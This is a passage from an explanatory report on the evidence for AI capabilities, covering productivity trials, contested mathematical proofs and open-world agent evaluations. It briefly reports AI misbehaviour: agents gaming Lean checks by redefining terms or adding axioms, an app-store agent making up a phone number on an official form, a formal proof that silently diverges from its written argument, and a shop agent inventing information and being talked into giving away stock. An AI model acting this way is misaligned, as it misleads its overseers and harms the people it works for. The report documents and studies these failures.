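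Most of the effect also faded. Among participants from the first three experiments who replied to a follow-up five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first.

### Programmers who expected to be faster

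The best-known trial of whether AI speeds up programming found that it slowed developers down, the opposite of what nearly everyone expected. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, such as fixing bugs and adding features. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

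Assigning tasks rather than people meant that each developer worked both with and without AI, so differences in skill between developers mattered much less. The developers also had to define each task before the coin toss. Otherwise, someone with AI might have split one job into three and appeared three times as productive. The outcome was the change in average working time,

S = (time with AI allowed / time with AI disallowed) − 1.

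Before they started, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Economists predicted 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Even after the trial, the developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. This gives some reason to doubt surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them.

The result applies to developers who knew their code extremely well and worked on projects with strict standards, so it may not hold for programmers in general. In METR's time-horizon work, AI agents had performed more like newcomers to a codebase than like its maintainers, who were much faster. Help at a newcomer's level may not save an expert much time, because the expert has to explain the job and check the result. The size of the slowdown is also uncertain, because the study had only 16 developers.

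METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI and the new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

By then, many developers didn't want to do half their work without AI. Some declined to join for that reason, and METR's pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed.

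Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks. AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the others, so it would save her 25% overall. If she keeps the first five out of the trial, the researchers will measure no saving. Random assignment can't correct this, because it only balances the tasks that enter the trial. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates, but it can't say by how much.

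### More code, but fewer extra releases

Because there is no reliable new trial, the best 2026 evidence on programmers' output is observational. Researchers follow programmers who chose when to use AI and try to adjust for the differences between them.

He and colleagues studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that it has accepted. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Among the 564 developers active in at least three months, the average number of pull requests written per active developer, merged or not, rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. The company's own measure, which counts merged requests per engineer and includes people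 who produced none that month, rose to 2.31 times the baseline.

Not all of that increase is due to AI. He and colleagues estimated that AI had raised developers' output to 1.46 times its earlier level, based on comparisons with the developers' own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month. Two stricter methods gave average effects of adopting AI of only about 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant. He and colleagues argue that these methods miss gains that grow with experience. They may be right, but people also use AI more when they have more to do, and no statistical method can fully separate the two explanations.

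The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median request grew from 35 lines to 61. Reviewing the code became the harder part, as the number of requests per reviewer doubled and the share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. Reassuringly, the company did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, although that measure would miss code that works now but is hard to maintain later.

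Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the second figure could be due to chance. This finding fits well with METR's first trial, in which developers worked on large, mature projects.

In a larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to compare AI's effect on writing code with its effect on releasing software. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had AI. Developers who had adopted every generation of tools, up to agents that work unattended, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes) but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases (packaged versions that people can install).

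Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for the human work that follows it. If both inputs start at 1 and, for simplicity, have equal weight, the output of a stage is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

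where A is the code coming in and H is human effort on the next stage. The exponent −3 comes from 1 − 1/0.25. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%, because people still have to review the code, test it and decide what to release.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet.

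### Novices in a biology laboratory

Most of these studies measure work done entirely on a screen. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with physical work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted a series of biology procedures without human guidance, and assessors who didn't know which group each participant was in judged the results.

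The main outcome was completing a sequence of three procedures. Four of the 77 people with AI managed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could not have detected a modest benefit. The confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the control group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and a pooled analysis of all five suggested that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, though that estimate is also consistent with no effect. The models of mid-2025 therefore didn't turn many beginners into competent laboratory workers in eight weeks, but they may have helped to a lesser degree.

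Hong and colleagues had picked those models for their high scores on biology benchmarks. Such models do help novices a great deal with computer-based biology problems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

The benefit probably shrank in the laboratory for several reasons. A benchmark gives the model a complete question, while a beginner has to work out what to ask and notice when an answer is wrong. Laboratory work also requires someone to carry out the answer by hand, which a written test does not, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The comparison group matters too, because uplift is measured against what people can already do. Hong and colleagues' control group could use the internet, and METR's developers had years of experience with their code, so even a model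 that scores very well on benchmarks could add little for either group.

### A robot dog, ten months apart

Uplift was much larger in Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), a one-day experiment held in August. Anthropic randomly split eight of its employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked each team to get a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. The team that could use Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both teams finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude followed bad advice from the internet and needed a hint from the organisers.

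This is weak evidence about the size of the benefit. Each condition had only one team, so the team with Claude would have had an even chance of winning if Claude had made no difference. The participants also used Claude every day at work, and Anthropic notes that people who weren't used to AI would probably have coped better without it.

Anthropic repeated most of the programming tasks with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, working alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, report the times for the four tasks that both human teams had completed:

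| | Total time for the four tasks |
|---|---|
| Team without Claude, August 2025 | 361 minutes |
| Team with Claude, August 2025 | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone, reported June 2026 | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

In August 2025, the best Claude model of the time could not connect to a robot by itself. Within ten months, a newer model was about 19 times faster than four people working with the old model's help. The newer model still couldn't use the robot to fetch a ball, because it moved the robot too clumsily to nudge the ball back. The human teams' programs had also failed at this, though a researcher with more robotics experience later succeeded.

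Trials with people go out of date quickly because recruiting them, running the sessions and analysing the results takes months, during which companies release new models. Hong and colleagues, for example, published in February 2026, six months after their last session. Some findings stay relevant for longer, such as the finding that AI systems can beat elite debaters by text, since newer models are unlikely to be worse at it unless their developers restrict them. A trial that finds little or no uplift is evidence only about the models used and how well the participants knew how to use them.

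The participants also change. METR found that developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and it is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay so that more developers will accept being in the group without it.

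## Problems whose answers were not known

Contamination can inflate a benchmark score, but nobody can train a system on an answer that has not been published. Other people can also check a new result afterwards. The setters of new contest problems already know the answers, the answers to prediction tournament questions will soon come out, and open problems have no known answer.

### Contests with fresh problems

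At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school pupils, contestants write proofs for six new problems in two sessions of four and a half hours each. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six and scored 35 points out of 42, the threshold for a gold medal. The IMO's graders marked Google's proofs. OpenAI had three former medallists mark its entry, which left more room for leniency, but it published the proofs so that others could check them. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's systems had reached the silver standard, but people first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and one solution took three days.

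Scoring the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) requires less judgement, because software runs each program on hidden test cases. At the 2025 world finals, OpenAI's entry solved all 12 problems, Google's solved 10, and the best human team solved 11.

These results are good evidence of skill at hard problems under time pressure. However, the setters choose problems with short solutions that a talented student can find in an afternoon, and researchers have no guarantee that their problems have such solutions.

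The First Proof project comes closer to research by using problems that mathematicians have solved in their own work but never published. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that in the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems, and thirty expert referees reviewed the 39 submissions without knowing their source. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution, but that total combines all the systems, so any single system may have solved fewer.

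### Predictions made before the answer is known

Biologists have run a blind test of this kind since 1994. In CASP, a biennial contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, laboratories hold back structures that they have measured but not yet published, and the entrants predict them from the protein's chemical sequence. The main score is

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈)/4,

where P₁ is the percentage of the protein's building blocks that the prediction places within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their measured position, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4, and biologists regard scores around 90 as comparable with laboratory measurement. Nobody could put the result down to leaked answers, and it convinced many biologists almost at once.

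Forecasting tournaments also score predictions made before the answers are known, for events such as elections. A common measure is the Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An AI system won a forecasting tournament in 2026. It can't have memorised the outcomes, but luck matters much more in forecasting than in CASP. Suppose 50 unrelated events each have a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who always says 70% has only about a 78% chance of beating one who always says 60%. In a large field, the winner is likely to be both good and lucky, so repeatedly finishing near the top is better evidence of skill than a single win.

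### Sixty-eight open problems and a fixed budget

Companies usually announce the open problems that their systems solve but not the ones they fail to solve. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom, complains that successes "are announced and failures are not". He adds that the costs, the amount of human guidance and the overlap with existing literature are often unclear too.

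FrontierMath Erdős, a set of open problems Epoch AI released in September, fixes most of these things in advance. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom catalogues them on a website. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open in August 2026, looking for ones whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. An agent has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. It gets one attempt, without internet access or human help, and must stop after spending $300 or working for 72 hours.

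A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. It disproved problem 74, about colouring infinite networks, in 15 hours for $218, and proved problem 126, about prime factors of sums, in 16 hours for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

During that run Astra also disproved problem 1, arguably the most historic of the problems it solved, but the solution cost $405 and so doesn't count toward its official score. Epoch had metered Astra at an older model's prices, which let it overspend. Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It asks how small the largest member of a set of n whole numbers can be if every selection from the set has a different sum. The set 1, 2, 4 and 8, made by doubling, meets this condition. The set 3, 5, 6 and 7 also works, and its largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member must always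 be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, and Astra proved that no such fraction exists.

Epoch made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, which brought Astra's total to five. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

| Problem | Result | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
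| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

These costs give a rough idea of how Astra's score depends on the spending limit. With one attempt per problem, it would solve an average of about 0.3 problems at $100 each, 1.2 at $200, 2 at $300, 2.6 at $500 and 3.2 at $1,500. The figures for the higher limits may be too low, since some of the failed attempts might have succeeded with more money. But extra spending clearly did not always lead to a solution, since Epoch completed 172 attempts on 56 of the unsolved problems and none succeeded.

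The same model could therefore be said to solve 3% or 7% of the same list of open problems. A company with millions of dollars to spend and no preference among the problems should expect several solutions, but a mathematician with $300 and one particular problem in mind should not expect a solution. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems (25%) by 29 October, with many of the solutions coming from a single OpenAI release. That total combines everyone's efforts and includes results from a stronger, unreleased model.

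The official score may also understate mathematical ability, since an agent can find a correct argument and then fail to write it in Lean. In May, an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem with an 18-page proof. Burnham reports that the Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that the paper could cite.

### What a Lean proof certifies

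Lean's core program, the kernel, checks each step of a proof against fixed logical rules. If it accepts the whole proof, the theorem written in the file follows from Lean's axioms, whether a person or a language model wrote the proof. Someone still has to confirm that this theorem is the one mathematicians wanted. If someone translating the problem into Lean mistakenly wrote a condition that no number could meet, a claim about all numbers that meet it would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a proof of a line or two.

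Agents can also cheat by redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes easy, or by adding the conclusion as an axiom. Epoch therefore keeps its own copy of each statement and uses a checker called Comparator. It accepts a proof only if the statement and every definition behind it match Epoch's copy exactly and the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms. Comparator then runs the whole proof through the kernel again, away from the agent's computer.

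Even when Lean accepts a proof of the right theorem, that doesn't show that the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave Astra a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the product is −1 and the original expression is 1. When they asked Astra to write this argument in Lean, it produced a proof that Lean accepted, but that proof used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), instead of the ones in the written proof.

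### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. The institute accepts a proof of any of four statements. Under A and B, the flow always stays smooth, while under C and D, which allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, it can break down.

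In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D. In the solution, a smooth force acts on a fluid initially at rest, and a shrinking vortex spins faster and faster until its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. About 10,000 agents running an unreleased model took 88 hours to find the proof, and GPT-6 Astra wrote the Lean version in another 17 hours. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) cites an outside estimate that the output would have cost a customer around $22 million, roughly 70,000 times Epoch's limit for one problem.

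OpenAI's researchers gave the agents some help. They assigned different versions of the problem to different groups of agents. They also moved agents over from other problems once Navier–Stokes looked promising, showed them a related solution that other agents had found, and used another AI tool to pass useful ideas between groups. The researchers decided where to look and when to commit more computing power, though none of this amounts to supplying the proof.

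Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean files and found different arguments in them. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's derivatives up to order m using derivatives of another function up to order m + 4. The closest Lean theorem requires derivatives up to order m + 5, so it proves less. Another estimate differs in content and method. The researchers claim only that the Lean files don't verify the paper's proof, not that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem, and that OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two distinct proofs. The theorem is therefore probably true, but the paper still needs ordinary peer review.

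Two larger claims followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also posted a stronger Navier–Stokes result, in which the fluid breaks down without any outside force. By late November, outsiders had checked these claims to very different degrees.

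| Claim | What its authors released | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (OpenAI, September) | paper and Lean files | Hansen believes the Lean files solve the problem, but they don't match the paper |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of another Millennium problem (OpenAI, October) | no proof, as a committee is holding back all 1,147 pages | none |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge with Claude, November) | 17 million lines of Lean | two Lean organisations certified the statement and the proof |
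| Navier–Stokes without an outside force (Alpöge and Buckmaster, November) | 79-page paper, with a numerical certificate still to come | none |

The Riemann proof has by far the strongest confirmation. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintains its mathematical library, ran the proof through several independent checkers. Two of those checkers have formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that nobody outside the team had confirmed that the Lean statement was the Riemann hypothesis, but the two organisations' certificate also covers this.

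Alpöge chose the overall approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood. Claude then supplied key steps, some of which he says he doesn't fully understand. Mathematicians can now be almost certain that the hypothesis is true, but most had long believed it and hoped a proof would explain why.

### How many problems did the system fail to solve?

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by its unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt. If so, most of these solutions cost a tiny fraction of what OpenAI spent on Navier–Stokes.

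Outsiders can't yet check that account. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland says he would treat claims about single agents and single prompts as unverified until other people can use the model and replicate the results. The proofs themselves are easier to check, but Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that only 127 of the solved problems came with Lean code at first. OpenAI has since withdrawn three manuscripts, and *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) notes that none of them had Lean proofs.

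Other projects have published their successes and the number of problems they tried. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which searches for Lean proofs, attempted 353 statements of Erdős problems and 492 conjectures about number sequences. *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026) gives the results, including solutions to nine open Erdős problems.

| Project | Tried | Reported successes | Share |
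|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Erdős, official run | 68 | 2 | 3% |
| AlphaProof Nexus on Erdős problems | 353 | 9 | 3% |
| AlphaProof Nexus on number sequences | 492 | 44 | 9% |
| OpenAI's unreleased model, October | about 4,000 | 372 groups | 9% |

The percentages can't be used to rank the systems, because the problems differ so much in difficulty. The 353 statements were those that volunteers had already translated into Lean. They included easier variants and parts of larger problems, and according to Adamczewski and Bloom, the nine successes unambiguously settled only four problems. OpenAI's 9% probably overstates the rate of complete solutions, since some groups report only progress on a problem. OpenAI also hasn't disclosed which problems its model failed on, so outsiders can't tell whether the model solved the hard ones or just the easy ones.

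Leaving out failures also understates costs. AlphaProof Nexus spent a few hundred dollars on each Erdős problem it solved. If it had spent $300 on every statement it tried, each success would have cost about $11,800, counting the failures.

### When the answer was already there

People may consider a problem open only because they haven't noticed a published solution. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). GPT-5 had instead found published papers that contained the solutions. Bloom's website listed the problems as open because he didn't know of those papers. Finding them was useful, but it was evidence of skill at searching the literature rather than at proving theorems.

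Bloom chose the 68 problems partly to avoid this. Many of the Erdős problems that AI systems solved earlier were obscure, and their solutions were small changes to well-known methods. Most of his 68 have attracted decades of attention, so an overlooked solution is much less likely. Even so, a new proof may mostly recombine known ideas, and specialists can take months to judge how much is original.

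The use of unpublished work is harder to rule out. Alpöge and Buckmaster had used language models to settle a simpler version of the Navier–Stokes problem, without viscosity. OpenAI began its own effort later, after hearing rumours that turned out to be about them. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI's model may have drawn on his unpublished work. OpenAI denies this and says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release. It concedes that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products may have helped to improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. The two proofs differ a good deal, which makes copying less plausible, but outsiders can't inspect the training data.

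Biologists had a similar argument the same month. Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If that account is right, Claude received the findings in conversation, so checking its training data for leaks would have missed them.

Anthropic's claim that Claude "helped" can be true even if the Copenhagen group is right about everything. But the dispute affects what the discovery shows about Claude's ability. Finding an unknown system in raw data would be strong evidence that Claude can make discoveries, while explaining a system that specialists had already found and described would be evidence that it is a useful assistant. To tell which happened, biologists would need to see what the group gave Claude, what Claude added and which of its additions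 later experiments confirmed. They could also give a fresh copy of the model only the data that was public beforehand and see how much of the discovery it could reproduce.

### Withdrawing human guidance

*ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI systems depend on this kind of help. The benchmark has 60 research projects in 11 fields, from astronomy to robotics. The projects have reference solutions, so they aren't open problems. Each comes in several versions that have the same goal, data and scoring but differ in the information they give the agent. For a project about a physical system that changes over time, the fullest version gives the equations and a procedure for solving them. The next gives only the type of equation and some suitable methods. Another gives just the data, the goal and the required outputs, and the last adds irrelevant information.

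| What the agent receives | Average score of 18 systems | GPT-5.6 Sol, highest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 50.9 | 71.8 |
| Method only | 29.1 | 49.6 |
| Goal and data only | 26.6 | 51.6 |
| Goal and data, plus distractions | 27.0 | 50.4 |

Nearly all of the drop came from losing the procedure. Removing the name of the method too lowered scores by only another 2.5 points on average, and it didn't lower Sol's score at all. The systems could apparently choose a reasonable method but had trouble turning it into a series of steps that worked. A scientist who gives an AI system a detailed plan may therefore be supplying the part that is hardest for the system, even if the system does all the calculations.

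Sol had the best score without guidance, 51.6, but Zhou and colleagues report no results for GPT-6 Astra or the models behind the autumn's proofs. Those models might do much better. A mathematical agent can also check its steps with Lean thousands of times before anyone sees the result, but few of the sciences in ASI-Bench have a checker that reliable.

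## Agents given a whole job in the real world

Projects in the Remote Labor Index start from a finished brief, and those in ASI-Bench have a reference solution. Many real jobs also involve passwords, official forms, delays and other people, and nobody can say in advance exactly what counts as doing them well. Since 2025, researchers have given agents whole jobs of this kind and studied the results in detail. The trials are too expensive to repeat often, so they provide little evidence of how agents perform on average, though much can be learned from a single attempt.

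### Five dimensions

Kapoor and colleagues call these trials open-world evaluations and distinguish them from ordinary benchmarks along five dimensions.

| Dimension | Typical benchmark | Open-world evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) | live users, services or platforms |
| Complexity and duration | minutes or hours of human work | days or weeks of human work, in many connected steps |
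| Number of tasks | dozens or hundreds | one or a few |
| Human intervention | only to set up the test | allowed when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested |
| Method of evaluation | one average score | close reading of the agent's logs, which record its actions and reasoning |

No single dimension determines whether an evaluation counts as open-world. Kapoor and colleagues include Claude's Pokémon run, even though it took place in a sandbox, because it was one very long task that observers followed in detail. An agent doing real work for a company doesn't count unless someone publicly documents what the agent did and what people did.

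The aim is to find the most an agent can do under favourable conditions. A task that takes $1,000 and some human help today may soon be cheap and automatic, so a single success gives companies and governments time to prepare.

### An app for the iPhone

Kapoor and colleagues set up a project called CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) to run open-world evaluations regularly. In the first one, an agent had to write an iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The app was simple because the researchers mainly wanted to test whether the agent could get through the submission process. Apple requires security certificates, screenshots, a privacy policy on a public web page and several questionnaires, and its staff then review the app.

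The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, an open-source harness for long tasks. It had a virtual Mac, an email address, and accounts with GitHub and Apple. The setup took about eight hours of human work and $50 in model fees. The researchers did two dry runs, which they stopped before submission.

They told the agent that this was an evaluation and that they would count avoidable requests for help. Knowing this matters less in a test of capability than in a test of behaviour, because it doesn't make an agent able to publish an app.

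The agent took 45 minutes to write an app for breathing exercises, publish its privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. People stepped in five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or a crash in OpenClaw. For example, Apple prevents software from approving sensitive security prompts, so a person had to do it. The fifth was the agent's fault, because it couldn't find login details that the researchers had already given it. When they suggested that it reuse them, it found a stored key that let it check on the app without logging in.

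The whole job cost about $1,000, but writing and submitting the app cost only $25. Nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied, because the researchers had set the agent to wake up every five minutes instead of OpenClaw's usual 30. Partway through the wait, the agent started passing these checks to subagents and keeping shorter notes, although nobody had asked it to save money. Its running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of checking would have cost about $8,400.

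### What a pass or a fail would have hidden

The app has a sound switch that does nothing, and the agent's screenshot for the store page has obvious formatting errors. Apple approved the app anyway, so its approval is weak evidence of quality. A benchmark that checked only whether the app reached the store would have recorded a pass.

A simple pass would also have hidden the fact that the agent made up a phone number, which a firm would want to know before letting it fill in a tax return. When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent entered one reserved for use in fiction, even though it asked for help with its login details during the same job. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that telling the agent they would count its requests for help encouraged it to make something up. They discovered the number only when they read the logs.

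A benchmark that allowed no human help might instead have recorded a failure, because the agent would have got stuck at Apple's security prompts, and that result would have hidden how close it came to doing the whole job alone. Kapoor and colleagues thought it came close enough that they warned Apple four weeks before publishing. A spammer would have to set up the harness only once, and writing and submitting 1,000 apps at $25 each would cost $25,000.

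Apple's reviewers raised no substantive objections, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agent could have understood a rejection and fixed the app.

### A C compiler for $20,000

A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions that a processor can run. In February 2026, Carlini reported in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that 16 Claude agents had written a compiler for the programming language C from scratch. They needed nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 in model fees. The 100,000-line compiler can build the Linux operating system for three families of processors.

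According to Kapoor and colleagues, the project took two weeks, and the compiler passed 99% of the "torture tests" for GCC, a widely used free compiler. The project's compiler also compiled the database PostgreSQL and the video game Doom.

Programmers soon found faults. The first complaint on the project's public page was that the compiler failed on "hello world", the tiny program beginners write first. The programs it produces are less efficient than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. Once the compiler's own code reached about 100,000 lines, fixing one bug tended to break something else. *Link* (2026), a blog post about the project, adds that the compiler can't produce the 16-bit code Linux needs to start on an ordinary PC, so another compiler has to produce that part.

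Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He thinks software design and long-term maintenance will matter more as AI takes over writing code.

Enthusiasts and critics were partly answering different questions. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the project never made clear what it was measuring. The project is strong evidence that agents can work productively for two weeks on a well-specified program, but much weaker evidence that they can produce software other people could rely on.

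The task also suited the agents unusually well. Carlini didn't write the compiler himself, but he designed the tests and the harness that gave the agents feedback. C has a written standard and decades of test programs, and GCC's source code is public, so Claude had probably seen a lot of compiler code in training. A Cloudflare engineer had similar advantages when he used Claude to rebuild the web framework Next.js for about $1,100. The new version covered 94% of the original's features, but existing test suites defined what it should do, and a tool called Vite supplied much of the functionality. Neither project shows how well agents would do if they had to work out for themselves what the software should do.

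### A shop run by Claude

In Project Vend, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs put Claude in charge of a shop. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. Kapoor and colleagues describe three phases.

| Phase | Business | Money made or lost |
|---|---|---|
| One, from June 2025 | a small automated shop in Anthropic's office, run by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | substantial losses |
| Two, later in 2025 | shops in several locations, run by newer models | a profit each week, according to Anthropic, though journalists talked the agent into giving away stock |
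| Three, from 2026 | a shop in San Francisco with a three-year lease and human employees | no result by May 2026 |

Claude lost money in phase one because it planned poorly, made up information and gave overly generous discounts. The newer models did much better with ordinary customers. Then staff at the *Wall Street Journal* tried to manipulate the agent and got it to give away goods. KataGo similarly beat players who played normally but lost to an amateur who knew its weakness. Being open to manipulation is a serious flaw in a shopkeeper, because a shop on a public street can't choose its customers.

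Profit is an attractive measure because it doesn't depend on a grader's opinion. But Kapoor and colleagues list the cost of running Claude as undisclosed, so the weekly profits may not have covered the model's fees. Nobody ran a similar shop without AI for comparison, and a machine with fixed prices that reordered whatever sold out might have made money too.

A simulation can include that comparison. In CEO-Bench, built by researchers at Princeton University, agents run a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reports that most of the models went broke and that a simple set of rules with no AI beat nearly all of them. The simulation has no real customers, but in it a few sensible rules were enough to keep a company afloat for 500 days.

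### Two research papers

The next CRUX experiment tested whether agents can do AI research. Benchmarks of this ability usually give an agent a number to improve, such as a small model's training speed, so they don't test whether it can choose what to investigate or decide when to start again.

Some developers have instead submitted AI-written papers to conferences, but acceptance decisions are unreliable. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Developers can also submit many papers and announce only the ones that get in. Trehan and Chopra (2026) avoided this selection in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* by reporting all four of their attempts to have agents produce a paper. Three attempts failed, and the fourth produced a paper that was accepted by a venue requiring AI systems as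 first authors.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried another method, called shadow evaluation, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS but not yet public, and gave it to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One of each paper's authors then graded the agent's work as a conference reviewer would. The agents couldn't find the answers online or remember them from training, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

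The questions were:

- Can researchers break a language model's personality down into separate traits, and control those traits by changing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training)?
- Can they build an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data? It should go off when a change in the incoming data makes the model less accurate, and stay silent when the change is harmless.

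For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 in model fees, rented graphics processors for its experiments and full access to the web.

The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. Kirgis and colleagues had asked their collaborators beforehand whether the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, and nine of the 11 who answered expected them to. The researchers had to patch a fault in OpenClaw, but the agents solved every other technical problem themselves.

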